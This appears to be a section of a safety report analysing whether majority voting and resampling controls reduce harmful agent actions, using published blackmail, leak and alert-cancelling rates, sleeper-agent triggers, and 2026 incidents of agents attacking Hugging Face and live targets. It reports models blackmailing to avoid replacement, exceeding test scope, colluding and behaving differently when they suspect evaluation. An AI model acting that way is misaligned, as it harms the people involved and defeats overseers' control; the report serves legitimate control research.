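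The vote works the same way for both motives. If the harmful choice depends on a feature of the context, such as the note or the planned migration, that feature is present in every draw, so the five draws mostly repeat one decision.

The motive affects which other remedies are likely to work. Correcting the note should fix the reliable accidental failure, since the agent meant to delete something worthless. It would probably not stop an agent that knowingly deletes the database to block a migration, because that agent already has the facts right. A second model might refuse to take part in deliberate harm, but an incorrect document could mislead both models.

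Some reliable choices fit neither description well. In Libert and colleagues' financial-service scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed details of the data policy nearly every time. They then added a message from the legal team saying that the internal documents contained errors, and had the customer ask to read the policy online instead. In some of the transcripts, Sonnet still insisted on giving the details. They attribute this to a firm commitment to transparency, which is usually a good quality in an agent. Resampling would probably have produced more such disclosures.

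### Blackmail in a test scenario

The best-known measurements of deliberate and reliable harm come from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025. It tested 16 models from several companies in the role of "Alex", an agent that could read a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that day with a model that had different goals.

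The researchers sampled each model 100 times on the same prompt, so their rates are direct estimates of p in one context. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed the executive in 96% of samples. The next table applies the earlier formulas to five of the measured rates. The last three columns are this report's calculations and assume independent draws.

| | Measured blackmail rate | Majority of five | Unanimity of five | Best of 16, perfect scorer |
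|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 82% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 94% | 33% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 52% | 3.5% | 0.002% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 2.7% | 0.008% | about 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0.6% | 0.0006% | about 0 |

Twelve of the 16 models had a blackmail rate above one half, so a majority vote would have made blackmail more likely for those twelve. Deliberate harm can also be fairly random, as it was for GPT-4o and Qwen3, and a vote would have removed most of it in those two models.

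These calculations rest on two assumptions that make the controls look better. The first is that the operator's code can recognize the same threat in differently worded emails. The second is that every other action is safe, and some weren't. In one sample, Claude Sonnet 3.6 didn't threaten the executive but told his wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automatic security alert. Gemini 2.5 Flash once emailed every employee about the affair. A scorer that looked only for blackmail could have ranked either message as a good alternative.

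The models' written reasoning suggests that the harm was deliberate. Grok 3 Beta, for example, wrote that using the affair was "risky and unethical" but did it anyway. However, Anthropic cautions in the study that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action.

### Which features of the context mattered

The high rates depended on specific features of the scenario. Without the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone in 100 samples, so p for Opus 4 fell from about 96% to below 3%. Removing only the conflict cut GPT-4.1's rate from 80% to about zero, but Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of samples.

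In a second scenario, a company claiming to be a rival asked Alex for confidential defence blueprints. The researchers kept the conflict over goals but assured the model that nobody would replace it. Claude Sonnet 3.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the documents in all 100 samples. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them in only 4%, although it had blackmailed the executive in 65%. Qwen3, by contrast, leaked them in 76% and had blackmailed the executive in 9%.

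An operator who required Sonnet 3.7 and Qwen3 to agree would therefore have cut the harm to about 6% in the first scenario and 3% in the second. Other pairs would have achieved much less. For example, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which come from different companies, would have agreed on blackmail 92% of the time. If all 16 models had voted, more than half would have chosen blackmail in about 85% of votes. Consensus sampling would also have worked poorly, because its guarantee depends on the safest models in the group, and even the four safest averaged 8.5%.

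The researchers developed the blackmail scenario using only Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, so they didn't expect it to work so well on other companies' models. This is evidence that different models can share a reliable failure even when no one was looking for a shared one.

Direct instructions reduced harmful actions by varying amounts. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a version of the leak scenario that included the threat of replacement, the leak rate fell from 96% to 75%. Because the blackmail rate is now below one half, a vote of five would reduce it further, to 27%. The leak rate is still above one half, so a vote would raise it to 90%, undoing most of the improvement. An operator should therefore measure p again after adding an instruction and before adding a vote.

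In another version, the prompt told Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It concluded that the scenario was real in 21.4% of 500 samples, and it blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It concluded that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of samples, and it blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It reached no conclusion in the rest, for which the researchers gave no separate blackmail rate.

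The overall p in this version must have been between 16% and 30%, so a vote over complete answers would have lowered it to between about 3% and 16%. But if an agent writes in an early step that the scenario is real, and that text stays in the history, a vote of five on the next action would raise the chance of blackmail from 55% to 59%. The disk-space agent has the same problem, since every vote taken after its bad description of the database inherits the mistake.

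### How far the blackmail rates generalise

Anthropic designed the scenario to elicit harmful actions. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave more often, and removed the honest alternatives. For example, the emails implied that the rest of the board could not be reached and that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. At the time, the researchers knew of no case of a model misbehaving this way in a real deployment.

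The 96% is therefore good evidence that p can be very high in some context, but it doesn't show how common such contexts are. If one arose in one task in a million, it would add about one in a million to Opus 4's average harm rate. A test that sampled ordinary tasks would almost certainly miss it, and voting wouldn't prevent the harmful action when that context arose.

An independent replication in May 2026 used newer models and varied the instructions more widely. It covered 22 models from nine developers and sampled each tested condition 100 times at a temperature of 1. It also included Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which the model can cancel an emergency alert and let the trapped executive die.

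Several rates were at or near 0% or 100%. DeepSeek V3.2 cancelled the alert in all 100 samples, leaked documents in 98% and blackmailed in 94%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had rates of 0% or 1% in every condition tried. A model's rate in one scenario did not reliably predict its rate in the others. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed but leaked documents in 49% of samples, and Kimi K2.6 blackmailed in 71% but cancelled the alert in only 4%.

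Changing the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, could move p across almost its whole range. The table shows DeepSeek V4 Pro's leak rates from the replication, with the effect of a vote added.

| Instruction in the system prompt | Measured leak rate | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Do not jeopardise human safety | 12% | 1.4% |
| No added instruction | 54% | 57% |
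| All strategies are acceptable | 100% | 100% |

The same vote on the same model would remove nearly nine-tenths of the harm in the first row and none in the third. But the safety instruction was less effective against blackmail, lowering the same model's rate only from 99% to 64%. A vote of five would raise that rate to about 75%.

The zeros for the newer Claude and GPT models may reflect better training, but they may also reflect how well known the scenario is, since Sonnet 4.6 identified it as a test in its reasoning. Even if no model had recognized the scenario, 100 samples without the harmful action would only show that p in that context is probably below 3%. The same models might still fail reliably in a different scenario.

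### Triggers planted by training

The harmful choice can also depend on a detail that looks irrelevant. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, but the planted behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models.

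An operator who tested such a model only with the year set to 2023 could draw thousands of programs without seeing the planted behaviour. In 2024, every context would contain the trigger. Whether a vote helped would depend on p in those contexts, since a trigger can make harm much more likely without making it certain. The experiment shows that dependence on a trigger can exist and resist safety training. Because the researchers planted it, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a dependence.

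### Changing the wording instead of drawing again

Changes irrelevant to the decision can shift p about as much as a planted trigger. Libert and colleagues showed this with the insider-trading scenario from their temperature sweep. They kept the facts and trade-offs the same but varied the names of the AI system, company, manager and traded stock. They also varied the tool names, formatting and message wording, separately and in combination. They ran each version 300 times per model at a temperature of 0.7.

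Llama 3.3 70B made the illegal trade in 0% of runs with some company names and 88.7% with others. With 300 runs per name, chance can't explain the gap. Rates also varied by company name for DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small, each by about 71 percentage points, and for Qwen3 235B, by 49 points. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the trade in 27,000 runs, though they may have recognised the published scenario.

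Across the four models that sometimes made the trade, changes to the wording and sentence structure had the largest effect. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was above 0.53 for these changes, between 0.20 and 0.25 for company names and formatting, and between 0.11 and 0.16 for the other names. The modest average for company names hides their very large effect on Llama, so an operator can't use an average over several models to decide which details are harmless.

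Newer models are sensitive to wording too. In the researchers' own three scenarios, rewording changed the action rate by more than 50 percentage points for eight of nine models in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An action can therefore be almost certain under one wording and almost absent under another, though these are changes in the action rate, not in harm.

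An operator could take advantage of this by rewording the task for each draw. Suppose half the possible wordings give a p of 89% and the other half give 0. These proportions are invented, because the published rates don't show how common the bad wordings are. The table gives the average chance of harm.

| | Same wording for all five draws | New wording for each draw |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 49% | 40% |
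| Unanimity of five | 28% | 1.7% |

Using a new wording for each draw helps the unanimity rule much more than the majority vote, because five bad wordings in a row are unlikely while three out of five are common. But the agent would then abstain about 93% of the time under the unanimity rule, compared with 22% if all five draws used the same wording. An operator with a recurring task would do better to measure p under several wordings in advance and use one with a low p. That wording would still need testing in other contexts, since a company name that was harmless in one scenario might not be in another.

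Rewording works only if the wording is part of the cause. For agent B, the operator would have to remove the outdated note or check it against the files in use. Rewording is also more than a sampling control, because it changes the context and therefore p.

### What the 2026 incidents reveal about p

Real incidents are less contrived than a blackmail scenario, but their harm rates are harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

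Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, while dividing it by the number of agents launched gives less than 4%. Neither figure is p, because the agents had different tasks, and those that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. The count also combines different models. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

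The 700 decisions weren't independent. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which others divided up and passed on. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this agent. Many agents also shared a false belief that the test's scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so both the misconception and a deliberate choice contributed to it.

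Correlation of this kind makes the 58% much less precise than it looks. If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, its standard error would be 1.4 percentage points. If they had acted in 12 groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.3 between members of the same group, it would be about 8 points. These group figures are invented, but they show why an operator shouldn't count agents that read each other's messages as independent samples. To be independent, each draw needs its own copy of the context from before any messages arrived.

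The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided contact between agents by testing models in simulation. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, and the testers switched off the classifiers that normally block supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

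We can compare the models using these rates, but each rate covers whole runs and could come from very different values of p. The next table shows what a majority vote of three at each step would do in three invented cases for Astra.

| Possible source of the 29.2% | Attack rate after voting |
|---|---|
| 100 independent steps in every run, each with a p of 0.34% | 0.4% |
| One decisive step in every run, with a p of 29.2% | 21% |
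| One decisive step, with a p of 100% in 29.2% of contexts | 29.2% |

The 29.2% figure alone doesn't show whether Astra's attacks are random draws or reliable choices. Repeating the runs from saved contexts could distinguish the two.

After the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so a clear instruction didn't bring p to zero in every context. Astra also often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. An operator who relies on abstention therefore needs a person to answer these requests, or an automated reply that refuses by default. AISI ran these tests in simulation, and its main reservation is that Astra may have noticed this and behaved differently.

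On 28 July, agents in an AISI cybersecurity exercise acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the ten and GPT-5.6 Sol for some. The exercise covered seven models and two simulated networks, according to AISI. If each model had an equal share of the runs, Mythos 5 would have acted out of bounds in between a third and a half of its runs, and most of the other models in none.

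Even a rate for Mythos 5 alone would average over two networks and many steps. The testers could learn more by saving the context just before the first out-of-bounds action in each of the ten runs and sampling the next action 20 times without executing it. If only one or two of the 20 samples were harmful, a vote at that step would probably have prevented the action. If all 20 were harmful, the testers would need to look for the cause in the context.
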